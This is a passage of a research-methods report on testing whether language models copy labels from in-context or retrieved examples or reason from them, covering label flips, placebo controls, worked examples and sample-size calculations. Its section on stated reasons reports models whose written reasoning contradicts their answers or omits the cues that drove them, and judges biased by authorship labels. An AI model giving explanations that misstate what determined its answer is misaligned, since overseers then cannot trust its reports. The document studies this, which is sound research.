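Grok's average accuracy hardly changed, because gains on other questions offset a 21-point fall on the worst tenth. The highest figures in the study were 13.6 points for instability and 53.2 points for the fall on the worst tenth. The affected questions also differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so an experimenter can't assume that the questions one model is sensitive to will also affect another.

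Some instability is due to chance, because a model that samples its answers will vary even when the prompt doesn't. To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues drew a simulated "before" and "after" from the answers to the unchanged prompt, and subtracted the resulting instability. The figures in the table already include this correction. Low instability can also be a floor effect. GPT-4.1's instability was only 1.0 point on the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark, but it got just 3.8% of those questions right to begin with.

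The made-up words were unrelated to the questions, whereas flipped labels are relevant to the query, so these numbers don't estimate the effect of a flip. In both cases, though, the net change in accuracy can hide how many answers changed. If a flip turns 15 answers out of 100 from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 3 points although 27 answers have changed. An experimenter should therefore report the two kinds of change separately, and compare them with the number of answers that change when the model answers the original prompt again. That number can be large, as the repeated decisions in Yao and colleagues' refund study showed.

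### Confusion, and how a placebo tests for it

A prompt in which every refund verdict contradicts the facts is unusual, especially if it also includes an instruction to apply the policy. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from this oddness, or just from changing the prompt at all.

Yang, Levy and colleagues found a case of the second problem. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they instead paraphrased part of each question without changing its meaning. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance, so the changes after the gender swap may not be evidence of gender bias.

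They propose using such paraphrases as a placebo. The experimenter measures what share of the tokens the real edit changes, then has a language model reword the original prompt so that about the same share changes but the meaning doesn't. For each query, the test compares two distances:

excess = distance(original, real edit) − distance(original, placebo)

The distance can be any measure of how far the model's answer probabilities moved. If the average excess is clearly above zero, the real edit had an effect beyond that of rewording alone. An earlier study of medical advice had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, but when this test was applied to it, only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant. Chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The test can still detect real effects, since it found a small but clear gender bias when models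 guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

None of this work used label flips, but the method applies easily to them. A flip changes one word per example, so a placebo could change one word in each past case, such as "returned" to "sent back". A closer match would replace APPROVE and DENY with ACCEPT and REJECT throughout, which changes the prompt in the same places but keeps every verdict correct. If the flip changes 30 answers out of 100 and the placebo changes 12, roughly 18 can be attributed to the flipped labels. Comparing only the falls in accuracy would be a mistake, because a placebo may make some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, and these changes would cancel out.

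Edits of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewrites preserving a text's meaning sometimes changed a model's internal activity more than edits that altered the meaning. Running several placebos is therefore worthwhile, because it shows how much their effects vary.

A paraphrase also can't reproduce the oddness of wrong verdicts, because it leaves all the verdicts right. With two labels, accuracy well below 50% is enough to rule out mere confusion. Three labels allow a better control. Suppose the possible verdicts are APPROVE, DENY and REFER. One version of the prompt moves every verdict one step along that list, with REFER becoming APPROVE, and the other moves every verdict one step back. Both versions are wrong about every case but follow a consistent rule, so they should be about equally confusing. For a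 request that deserves approval, a model that follows the labels will answer DENY in the first version and REFER in the second, while a merely confused model will give much the same mixture of answers in both.

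## Does the test still work when examples contain reasoning or the model thinks first?

Flipping labels can still show whether the answers in the examples affect a model that thinks before it answers. But when the examples also contain reasoning, the experimenter has to decide whether to change the reasoning or the answers, and either choice makes the result harder to interpret.

### What to flip in a worked example

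A worked example consists of a problem, the steps that solve it and the final answer. Chain-of-thought prompting often uses such examples to get the model to write out its own steps before it answers. The desk lamp from the refund example, unused and returned after 20 days, could appear in four versions:

| Version | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The limit is 30 days, and 20 is less than 30. | APPROVE |
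| Answer changed | The limit is 30 days, and 20 is less than 30. | DENY |
| Steps and answer changed | The limit is 14 days, and 20 is more than 14. | DENY |
| Steps changed | The limit is 14 days, and 20 is more than 14. | APPROVE |

If only the answer changes, it contradicts the example's reasoning steps. A model that still approves similar requests may have ignored the answer, or it may have read the steps and treated the answer as a mistake. If the model switches to DENY, it may have copied the answer or learned an odd but consistent rule to work through the steps and then give the opposite verdict.

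Changing the steps to match the new answer removes the contradiction, but then either change could have caused the model's new decisions. The new steps also state a rule, so a model that denies a request made after 20 days may be applying the 14-day limit it has just read without using the example's answer. Testing all four combinations of original and changed steps and answers would separate the two effects, much as Yao and colleagues separated facts from labels.

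The result would still depend on how the experimenter changed the steps. Changing a step to "The limit is 14 days" gives the model a new rule, but changing it to "20 is more than 30" introduces an obvious mistake that a capable model will probably ignore.

Arithmetic problems have no fixed set of labels, so an experimenter can't flip an answer such as 39 and can only replace it with another number. Copying is also less of a worry, because two arithmetic problems rarely have the same answer. A model that repeated an example's answer would nearly always be wrong.

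### Correct answers with invalid steps

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, did the reverse of a label flip. They kept the final answers correct but made the reasoning steps invalid. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35, and the question is how many remain. The valid steps add 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtract 35 to get 39. The invalid steps subtract 32 from 42 to get 10, add 35 to get 45, then subtract an unexplained 6 to get 39.

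The experiments tested text-davinci-002 on 800 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining several facts. The table gives accuracy for GSM8K and F1, out of 100, for Bamboogle.

| Steps in the examples | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None, only answers | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Out of order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
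| About something else | 11.0 | 23.9 |

With invalid steps in the examples, the model kept more than 80% of the score it had with valid ones. But part of that score doesn't depend on worked steps. Invalid steps preserved 73% of the gain that valid steps gave over answers alone in maths, and 76% on the factual questions.

When the model's final answer was right, its steps were nearly always valid, so it had not copied the faulty reasoning. But it was affected by whether the steps in the examples were relevant to their questions. When every example had unrelated steps, such as the chocolate problem with steps about the length of someone's hair, 15 of the 20 maths outputs the researchers read were also off topic.

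Wang and colleagues conclude that the examples taught the model little about how to reason and mainly showed it what form an answer should take. Min and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from random labels. The same objection applies here, because steps that go wrong in different ways don't demonstrate any one wrong method. A test closer to label flipping would use one wrong method throughout, such as adding wherever the problem calls for subtraction.

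The nine-point fall in maths is a net figure. The model was right with one kind of steps and wrong with the other on 196 of the 800 problems, and on 62 of those it was right only with the invalid steps. Some of these changes would probably have occurred with any rewording of the examples.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, tried smaller errors, such as 5 + 3 = 7 or a date two days off. The table shows what percentage of problems a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model solved.

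| Task | No steps | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 10.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 |
| Dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Sports | 71.1 | 93.7 | 46.0 |

The sports task asks whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The steps name the player's sport and the activity's sport, and the answer is yes if they match. Changing "basketball" to "soccer" in one step therefore changes which answer the steps support, whereas an arithmetic error such as 5 + 3 = 7 leaves the method intact. This may be why only the sports score fell sharply. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the model may have been actively producing wrong answers, but 46% on a yes-or-no task is too close to guessing to show that.

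Stronger models seem to depend less on the steps in the examples. None of Wang and colleagues' changes had much effect on Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on worked solutions to both kinds of task. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) likewise reports that invalid steps barely affected ChatGPT and GPT-4. A model that can already solve the problems has little need for the method in the examples, so these results are weak evidence of how it would use examples of an unfamiliar method.

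### Examples that the model writes itself

Yasunaga and colleagues introduced analogical prompting in 2023, which tells the model to recall a few problems relevant to the query, solve them, and then solve the query. Flipping labels is awkward here because the examples don't exist until the model has begun to answer. The model also draws on the same training for the examples and the answer, so a gap in its knowledge can cause errors in both.

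Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant or Random*, tested whether the examples need to be relevant. They asked GPT-3.5 to write relevant problems, random problems of the same or a different kind, or biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, the harder MATH benchmark, and five other tasks, including logical deduction and sorting words.

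| Examples | GSM8K | MATH | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.5% | 33.3% | 63.2% |
| Random, same kind | 75.1% | 36.3% | 60.4% |
| Random, different kind | 76.3% | 34.1% | 56.4% |
| Biology | 75.3% | 34.6% | 61.7% |

Relevant examples did best on the five other tasks and worst on both sets of maths problems. Photosynthesis doesn't map sensibly onto a word problem about chocolates, so the biology examples can't have helped by analogy. The study had no version without examples, so they may not have helped at all.

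The relevant maths problems may have been worse examples because GPT-3.5 made more mistakes in solving them. In a sample of 50 relevant and 50 random problems written for MATH, it solved 62% of the relevant ones correctly and 86% of the random ones. To test this explanation, the researchers moved the examples into a new prompt and changed their answers.

| Answers in the examples | GSM8K, relevant | GSM8K, random | MATH, relevant | MATH, random |
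|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own | 71.2% | 72.0% | 37.0% | 39.2% |
| From GPT-4, mostly correct | 75.2% | 75.6% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Random numbers | 70.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 37.8% |

The results only partly support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that the accuracy of the examples matters more than their relevance. For relevant examples on MATH, using GPT-4's answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using random numbers as answers lowered it by only 1.0. If the final answers were what mattered, replacing the 62% that were right with random numbers should have done more harm. GPT-4's answers may also have come with better worked steps, in which case both the final answers and the steps changed.

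Once the examples' answers were mostly correct, relevant examples beat random ones on MATH by 4.4 points, so relevance may help if the examples are right. But Qiu (2026) reports in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that even correct examples can lower accuracy.

So better performance with examples doesn't by itself show that a model is using analogy, and a study of analogy needs unrelated examples for comparison. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can draw an analogy when it has a sound example and needs the analogy to solve the problem, because GPT-3.5 often lacked a sound example and many of the GSM8K problems may not have required an analogy.

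### Retrieved solutions with different answers

In *ThinkRetrieve*, Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit from relevant examples. When a model is about to stop thinking, their program prompts it for a provisional answer. The program then searches about 310,000 solved problems for one similar to the query, inserts that problem and its solution, and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model reaches its text limit.

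Five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters all scored higher with relevant problems than with random ones on each of three maths benchmarks. The largest gap was on the AIME 2025 competition, where Qwen3-1.7B scored 35.6% with relevant problems and 27.8% with random ones. That gap is only about two of the competition's 30 problems, but the consistency across models and benchmarks makes chance a less likely explanation.

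The models could have improved by copying answers from retrieved solutions. The researchers checked a set of hard problems from the MATH-500 benchmark and found that the first problem retrieved never had the same final answer as the query. One query asked for a coefficient in the expansion of sin⁷x, while the retrieved problem asked for the sum of the squared coefficients in the expansion of cos⁷θ. The researchers also reran the method after removing every problem that shared the query's answer from the search, and accuracy did not fall.

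These checks rule out direct answer copying as the source of the gain on those problems. They don't cover SciQ, a multiple-choice science test that the study also used. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that its stored and test questions overlap substantially, so copying could have contributed there.

A model can also copy the method from a worked example. Worked examples are usually meant for this, but copying a method can fail in much the same way as copying a retrieved example's label. Singh and colleagues warn that when a retrieved problem differs from the query in an important way, the model may settle confidently on a wrong answer.

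Removing examples that share the query's answer works in maths because problems have so many possible answers. With only APPROVE and DENY, the same filter would leave only examples whose verdict is wrong for the query, much like the prompts that misled models in Long and colleagues' experiment.

### Does thinking stop a model from following examples?

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) gave models an instruction followed by examples that broke it. In one test, the user asks for the answer "USA" to every question, but the conversation contains 1 to 50 replies, written by the researchers, in which the assistant answers "EU". The model then answers the next question.

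In at least some tests, each of the 13 models followed the instruction less often as the number of contrary replies grew. When the instruction required a fixed phrase, the average rate of following it ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. The next table shows how often two models followed the instruction with and without thinking, averaged over all conversation lengths. The varied replies include translations, computer code and answers in a particular style.

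| | Fixed phrases | Varied replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no thinking | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B, no thinking | 2% | 4% |
| Hermes-4 70B, thinking | 68% | 60% |

Thinking delayed the switch to the examples' pattern but did not prevent it. Without thinking, Hermes followed the instruction at most half the time after a single contrary reply. With thinking, it took 31 contrary replies to reach that point for fixed phrases and 22 for varied ones. In the refund study, thinking also reduced the label effect but did not eliminate it.

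Unlike in a label flip, the examples in these conversations appear as the model's own earlier replies, which may make it more likely to stay consistent with them than with other people's cases. They also show one repeated behaviour instead of a reversed rule, so they are closer to a prompt in which every case has the same wrong label.

Flip tests mostly use one-word labels, so they may exaggerate how strongly examples affect a system that writes longer answers. In the study, all 13 models were tested without thinking, and on average they followed the instruction 27% of the time with fixed phrases and 43% with varied replies. In a follow-up with three models, sorting questions into "science" or "humanities" was about as fragile as repeating a phrase, even though the model had to read each question. Writing a few sentences on an unrelated topic held up at least as well as the other varied replies.

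### Can the model's stated reasons settle the matter?

When a model thinks first, its written reasoning may not show whether it copied. Camassa and Shiller print two examples of such reasoning from Hermes. In one, the user had asked for translations into Russian, but 43 earlier replies were in French. Hermes mentioned the conflict, wrote that the user had probably meant French, and answered in French. In the other, after eight replies of "EU", Hermes wrote that the earlier replies were mistakes and that "the response should be 'USA'", but still answered "EU".

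The French answer agrees with the written reasoning, and the "EU" answer contradicts it. An experimenter who saw only the answers would count both as following the examples, so the written reasoning does add information. But a reader who saw only the reasoning about "USA" would have predicted the wrong answer.

Models also predict their own behaviour poorly in these conversations. Before answering, each model predicted whether it would follow the instruction or the examples, and 83.5% of the predictions were right. Always predicting "the examples" would have been right about 73% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in 13.8% of cases but did so in 93.1%.

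A stated reason can also leave out what changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often relied on hidden cues in the prompt without mentioning them in their written reasoning, as Tapwal, Kumar and Maple recount in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). Later work found the same in models trained to reason at length. The reasons models gave in Yao and colleagues' refund study fit this pattern.

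Some written reasoning may have no effect on the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to answer at successive points in their reasoning. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer never changed from the one the model gave without reasoning. Many of those questions may have been easy, in which case sound reasoning would confirm the first answer. But if a retrieved label had determined that first answer, the reasoning would not have corrected it.

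Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested models' explanations by changing labels. They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to choose the better of two summaries, which in most tests were paraphrases by the same model. They labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program. They also tried swapping the labels, replacing them with official-looking but meaningless badges, and removing them. These labels described the items being judged rather than past cases, but the question about explanations is the same.

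Their main measure is the share of movement in the verdicts that goes in the direction the labels favour. For judges that gave a direct verdict, this share was 1.00 with the original labels and about 0 with swapped ones. These judges almost never called a tie without labels. If they still almost never did so with labels, any movement had to go entirely one way or the other, and even a tiny shift in the favoured direction would score 1.00. The two results would also arise if seeing any labels moved the judges towards the same summary. They are therefore weak evidence that the judges believed the labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gives better evidence that such labels matter, because most of its judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's, whoever produced it.

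The figures on explanations are also difficult to use. When the verdict stayed the same, explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). By the study's formula, that requires a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower, which is implausible for two short explanations of the same choice. Another measure, the share of explanations worded more like the label's description than its opposite, reached about 43% for Mistral-7B. An explanation unrelated to the labels would also be closer to one description or the other, so 43% means little without the figure for explanations written when the model was shown no labels.

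The result was clearer when the judges gave a first verdict under swapped labels and were then told the original labels. Between 76% and 85% of direct verdicts changed, although the summaries had not. Some judges might have changed their verdicts if simply asked again, but the researchers did not test this. When the judges first reasoned through set criteria, 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed. When they instead wrote notes with supporting quotations and then scored the summaries from those notes alone, only 5% to 22% changed.

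## Which experiment would separate reasoning from copying?

The experiment needs some queries where copying the examples' labels gives the right answer and some where it gives the wrong one. Flipping the labels reverses the answers of a model that copies, so its accuracy falls on the first kind of query and rises on the second, while the accuracy of a model that learns the rule from the examples falls on both.

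In the earlier example of 100 queries, a pure copier and a pure rule learner both dropped from 80 right answers to 20. The most common label among the retrieved cases is the right answer for 80 of those queries (the helpful queries) and the wrong answer for the other 20 (the misleading queries).

| | Right with correct labels | Right with flipped labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier, 80 helpful queries | 80 | 0 | −80 |
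| Copier, 20 misleading queries | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| Rule learner, 80 helpful queries | 64 | 16 | −48 |
| Rule learner, 20 misleading queries | 16 | 4 | −12 |

The totals are the same, but on the misleading queries the flip makes the more common label the right answer, so the copier improves. The rule learner gets worse whichever label is more common, because it now applies a reversed rule.

For a model that copies on only some queries, the earlier mixture formula gives a way to estimate how often it does so. With each fall written as a fraction, and a rise counted as a negative fall:

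share copied = (fall on helpful queries − fall on misleading queries) / 2

The result is 100% for the copier, whose falls are 1 and −1, and zero for the rule learner, whose falls are both 0.6. This derivation is original and assumes that the model copies equally often in both groups and that its rule works equally well in both.

Misleading queries may well be harder than helpful ones. If a rule learner got 68 of the 80 helpful queries right but only 12 of the 20 misleading ones, the formula would put copying at 25% even though the model had copied nothing. If it got fewer than half of the misleading ones right, its accuracy on them would rise after the flip, as a copier's would. So the experimenter should first check that the model can answer the misleading queries when the prompt states the rule.

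### Writing the prompts

When the search is good, few queries retrieve misleading cases, so it is easier to write such queries than to find them. Suppose each prompt contains nine past cases from the shop that refunds unused goods within 30 days, but doesn't state the rule. The query is a blue kettle returned after 60 days. Six of the cases are early returns that the shop approved, including a blue kettle returned after 12 days. The other three are late returns that it denied, including a toaster returned after 45 days. The most common label and the label of the most similar case are both APPROVE, but the right answer is DENY.

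Half of the misleading queries should reverse this arrangement, with an early return among mostly late ones. Otherwise, a model that tends to answer DENY would appear to be reasoning. Changing the order of the cases between runs guards against the model copying the last label.

### Conditions that remove other explanations

The condition with no examples measures the model's prior, which is how it answers from the question alone. *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019) shows why this matters. The researchers trained networks on visual puzzles meant to require carrying a relation from one row of pictures to another. A network that never saw the source row still got 97% right, so it can't have been drawing an analogy. When the researchers made every wrong option complete some other pattern, it scored 32%, not far above the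 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The prompt without examples should otherwise match the other prompts. Yao and colleagues' refund study included a search that returned nothing. DeepSeek approved 53.6% of requests after this empty search and 55.6% with no search, so the search step itself made little difference.

One condition gives the model the retrieved cases without their labels. If these cases raise accuracy as much as labelled ones do, the labels did not cause the gain. This condition also shows whether the facts alone affect the answer.

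**Labels without cases.** The experimenter blanks out the facts and leaves the nine verdicts. A model that repeats the most common or latest label will respond to a flip as strongly as before, while one that matches cases to the query has nothing to match. *Instruction Distillation* (2026) used a similar control to test whether written descriptions of training images drew on the images or only on their category names. The researchers had new descriptions written from the names alone, and the original descriptions gave higher accuracy in every comparison. Blank cases look odd, so a second version using borrowed cases with real facts is also useful.

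A model's prior about what the verdicts mean can keep it from following a flip. Replacing the verdicts with arbitrary labels, FOO and BAR, removes that influence. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that models struggled badly when they had to learn from examples alone that "yes" and "no" were swapped, and that further training helped considerably. FOO should stand for approval in half of the prompts and for denial in the other half.

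With nine cases split six to three, flipping a single label never changes which label is most common. Any change in the answer must come from that case or from the fact that the prompt changed at all. A placebo edit can measure the second effect.

### The deciding-feature test

The experimenter flips only the early kettle's verdict in one version of the prompt and only the late toaster's in another. The kettle looks most like the query, but the toaster shares the deciding feature, lateness. A model that copies from the most similar case will therefore change its answer when the kettle's verdict is flipped, while a model that compares the cases will change it when the toaster's is flipped.

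The experimenter has to define a deciding feature before seeing any answers. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* gives a definition from legal reasoning. A difference between two cases weakens a precedent if the side that won the precedent had a strength that it lacks in the new case, or has a weakness in the new case that it didn't have before. The customer won the early kettle case, so lateness counts as a deciding feature because it is a new weakness for the customer, while a change of colour would not count.

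*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) developed a small version of this test for any system that learns categories. Its example uses shapes and colours, but the same design applies to refunds. The query in each row is a late kettle.

| Labelled cases in the prompt | Answer by rule | Answer by overall similarity |
|---|---|---|
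| Early kettle FOO, late toaster BAR | Undecided | Undecided |
| Early toaster FOO, late toaster BAR | BAR | BAR |
| All three | BAR | Undecided |

With only the early kettle and the late toaster, the labels could depend on the product or on the timing, so the answer only shows which feature the model weights more heavily. Adding the early toaster shows that the label depends on timing, because the two toasters have different labels. A rule learner now answers BAR. A model that goes by overall similarity is still split between the labels, since the query shares its product with one case and its timing with another. Dasgupta and colleagues measure reliance on similarity as accuracy with the two toasters minus accuracy with all three cases.

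Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran this test on a 70-billion-parameter language model, using words for shapes and colours, with nonsense labels. The model favoured colour even when both features were equally informative, so the researchers used that preference as the baseline. Compared with that baseline, the model's answers shifted towards whichever feature decided the labels, but a 1-billion-parameter model's answers barely shifted.

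A refund test needs the same precaution, because any model trained on ordinary text will expect lateness to matter and could pass without learning anything from the cases. In half of the invented shops, refunds should depend on something less obvious, such as whether the item runs on mains power.

Yang and colleagues also checked their made-up-word test by deleting the example closest to the query. This weakened the copied answer, while deleting unrelated lines had little effect. The same check would work here, since deleting the early kettle example should make a surface copier less likely to answer APPROVE.

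### Expected results

The next table shows the expected number of right answers on the 20 misleading queries, always scored against the original answers. The figures were derived for this report. They assume that the prior, rule learning and case comparison each give the right answer on 16 of the 20 queries, and that a model with nothing to copy, learn from or compare falls back on its prior.

| Condition | Prior | Copying the commonest label | Copying the most similar case | Rule learning | Case comparison |
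|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| All labels flipped | 16 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 or 16 |
| No examples | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Cases without labels | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | Varies |
| Labels without cases, correct | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Labels without cases, flipped | 16 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Arbitrary labels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Only the early kettle flipped | 16 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
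| Only the late toaster flipped | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 4 |

When every label is flipped, a model that compares cases can get either of two scores, depending on whether it accepts the recorded verdicts or judges them by background knowledge. If it judges them, it scores 16 and looks like a model that ignored the cases. Arbitrary labels such as FOO distinguish these two models, because a model that ignores the cases can only guess what FOO means.

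Only the last row clearly separates rule learning from case comparison, and only if a model that compares cases relies on the single best match. That record has the wrong verdict, but the two other late returns have the right one. A rule learner should therefore still answer correctly, while a model that relies on the best match will copy the wrong verdict. But a model could also compare the query with all three late returns, and it would then behave like the rule learner.

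### Analysing the answers

The experimenter should run every query under every condition, then compare each query's answers and count the changes in each direction. Pairing answers usually reduces the number of queries needed. When comparing two models, it does so because they tend to get the same questions right. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that the standard unpaired formula typically gave a figure about twice as high for such comparisons. But a model that follows flipped labels is right exactly where it was wrong before. Pairing then raises the number of queries needed, and a calculator that ignores the pairing will give too low a figure.

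Repeated runs show how much the answers vary by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between repeated answers to the same question from the variation due to which questions a test contains. In paired comparisons, the variation between repeated answers was usually larger, so averaging several runs makes small differences between models much easier to detect. On a coding test with 164 questions, averaging cut the smallest detectable difference between typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

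Ten runs of 20 queries still cover only 20 queries. *evalci* (2026) warns that treating repeated answers as independent makes the margin of error look too small. The experimenter should average the runs for each query, then compare those averages.

Queries written under the same policy also tend to produce similar results. In Yao and colleagues' test with borrowed cases, the label effect had a p-value of 0.003 when the analysis treated each request as independent, and 0.055 when it used the nine policies as its units. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.) With five policies, the same kind of test can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, however strong the effect. Margins of error should come from resampling whole policies, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions when it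 has several paraphrases of each.

The experimenter should also write down the measures, exclusions and threshold for success before running the test. Yao and colleagues set a threshold of 0.05 and got 0.0504 for the label effect on requests outside their main selection. Leaving out some decisions whose stated reasons quoted the past cases gave 0.048. They reported that the effect missed the threshold, but a team without a fixed plan could easily have published 0.048 instead. To show that a model does not copy, the experimenter also needs to say in advance how small an effect counts as negligible, because failing to detect copying isn't evidence that there was none.

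### Why 20 misleading queries are too few

Kotawala gives a standard formula for the number of paired queries a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the 5% threshold, it comes to:

queries needed = 7.85 × variance of the change / (average change)²

Each query's change is +1 if its answer goes from wrong to right, −1 if it goes from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. For the pure rule learner, the average change is −0.6 and the variance is 0.64, so 14 queries are enough. Ignoring the pairing would halve the variance and reduce the calculated sample size to 7 queries.

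Twenty queries can therefore detect a pure strategy, but mixtures are much harder. Suppose the model copies on ten of the misleading queries and applies a rule on the other ten. All ten copied answers go from wrong to right. Of the ten rule-based answers, eight go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. In total 12 answers improve and 8 get worse, for an average change of +0.2 and a variance of 0.96:

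7.85 × 0.96 / 0.2² ≈ 190

With 20 queries, coin tosses would often produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8. The 95% interval for the net change runs from about −23 to +63 points, so it includes both a clear fall and a large rise. Even with the 80 helpful queries included, the estimated share of copied answers could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%.

If one query in five is misleading, finding 190 misleading queries means collecting about 950 queries. Writing them directly takes less work, but more are needed because several queries share each policy. If each policy supplies ten queries whose results have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction multiplies the 190 by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, which gives about 360 misleading queries from 36 policies. The exact figures depend on the assumed mixture, so a small pilot should come first.

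### What the design still cannot show

A model that copied on 37.5% of the misleading queries and applied the rule on the rest would show no net change on those queries, even though every answer had changed. Counting the changed answers wouldn't show which ones the model copied, either.

The idea of a mixture may be wrong. Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, discuss experiments in which people learned an explicit rule, saw examples of it, and then classified new items. Their error rates averaged only 5% to 9%, yet they recognised items that fitted the rule faster when those items resembled the examples in irrelevant ways. Brumby and Hahn simulated a system that chose between the rule and the remembered examples on each trial. It could match people's errors and speeds when they got no feedback. With feedback, the system learned to avoid the examples, but people were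 still influenced by them.

Similarity may therefore influence a decision that mostly follows a rule, and a language model could work the same way. Recording the probability of each label would help detect this, because a similar example with the wrong label might make the right answer less probable without changing the model's final choice.

A model that copies labels from cases that share the deciding feature will also pass the deciding-feature test. Gao and Gao's lookup works in much the same way, but matches cases by class. In Brumby and Hahn's simulation, too, following the rule is equivalent to comparing examples on only the relevant features.

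Hahn and Chater (1998) show in *Similarity and rules* that any rule can be restated as a measure of similarity on which two cases are alike whenever the rule gives them the same answer. They still think following a rule differs from using similarity, because a system follows a rule only if a stored rule causes its behaviour. Planets move as Newton's laws describe, for example, but no stored copy of those laws causes their motion. Answers alone may not reveal the difference, so they suggest also looking at how a system learns, how easily it can be changed and how it copes with noise.

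A model may also fail the test because it can't do anything better than copy. Yang and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty on the attention heads that favoured copying. The heads almost stopped attending to the misleading example, but the model still never produced the right word form. Comparing cases can be difficult even for much stronger models. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, reasoning models from 2025 were good at listing the differences between two cases, but identified the exact set of significant differences only 11% to 34% of the time.

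### Wording the claim

Suppose the experiment used 200 misleading requests and the model mostly behaved like a rule learner. A justified claim, with invented numbers, might read:

We tested the model on 200 refund requests where the most common verdict among the retrieved cases and the verdict of the most similar case were both wrong. Flipping all the retrieved verdicts lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points (95% interval 22 to 48). Flipping only the most similar case's verdict changed 6% of decisions, compared with 5% when we repeated the same prompt. On these requests, the model did not mainly copy the most common verdict or the most similar case's verdict. We can't tell whether it inferred a rule or matched cases by how late the return was.

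If accuracy in the same experiment fell from 80% to 20% when the labels were flipped, that would not show that the model reasons by analogy from past cases, because a model that only copies labels would produce exactly the same totals. It would be just as wrong to conclude that a model ignores past cases because its accuracy on the misleading requests stayed level.
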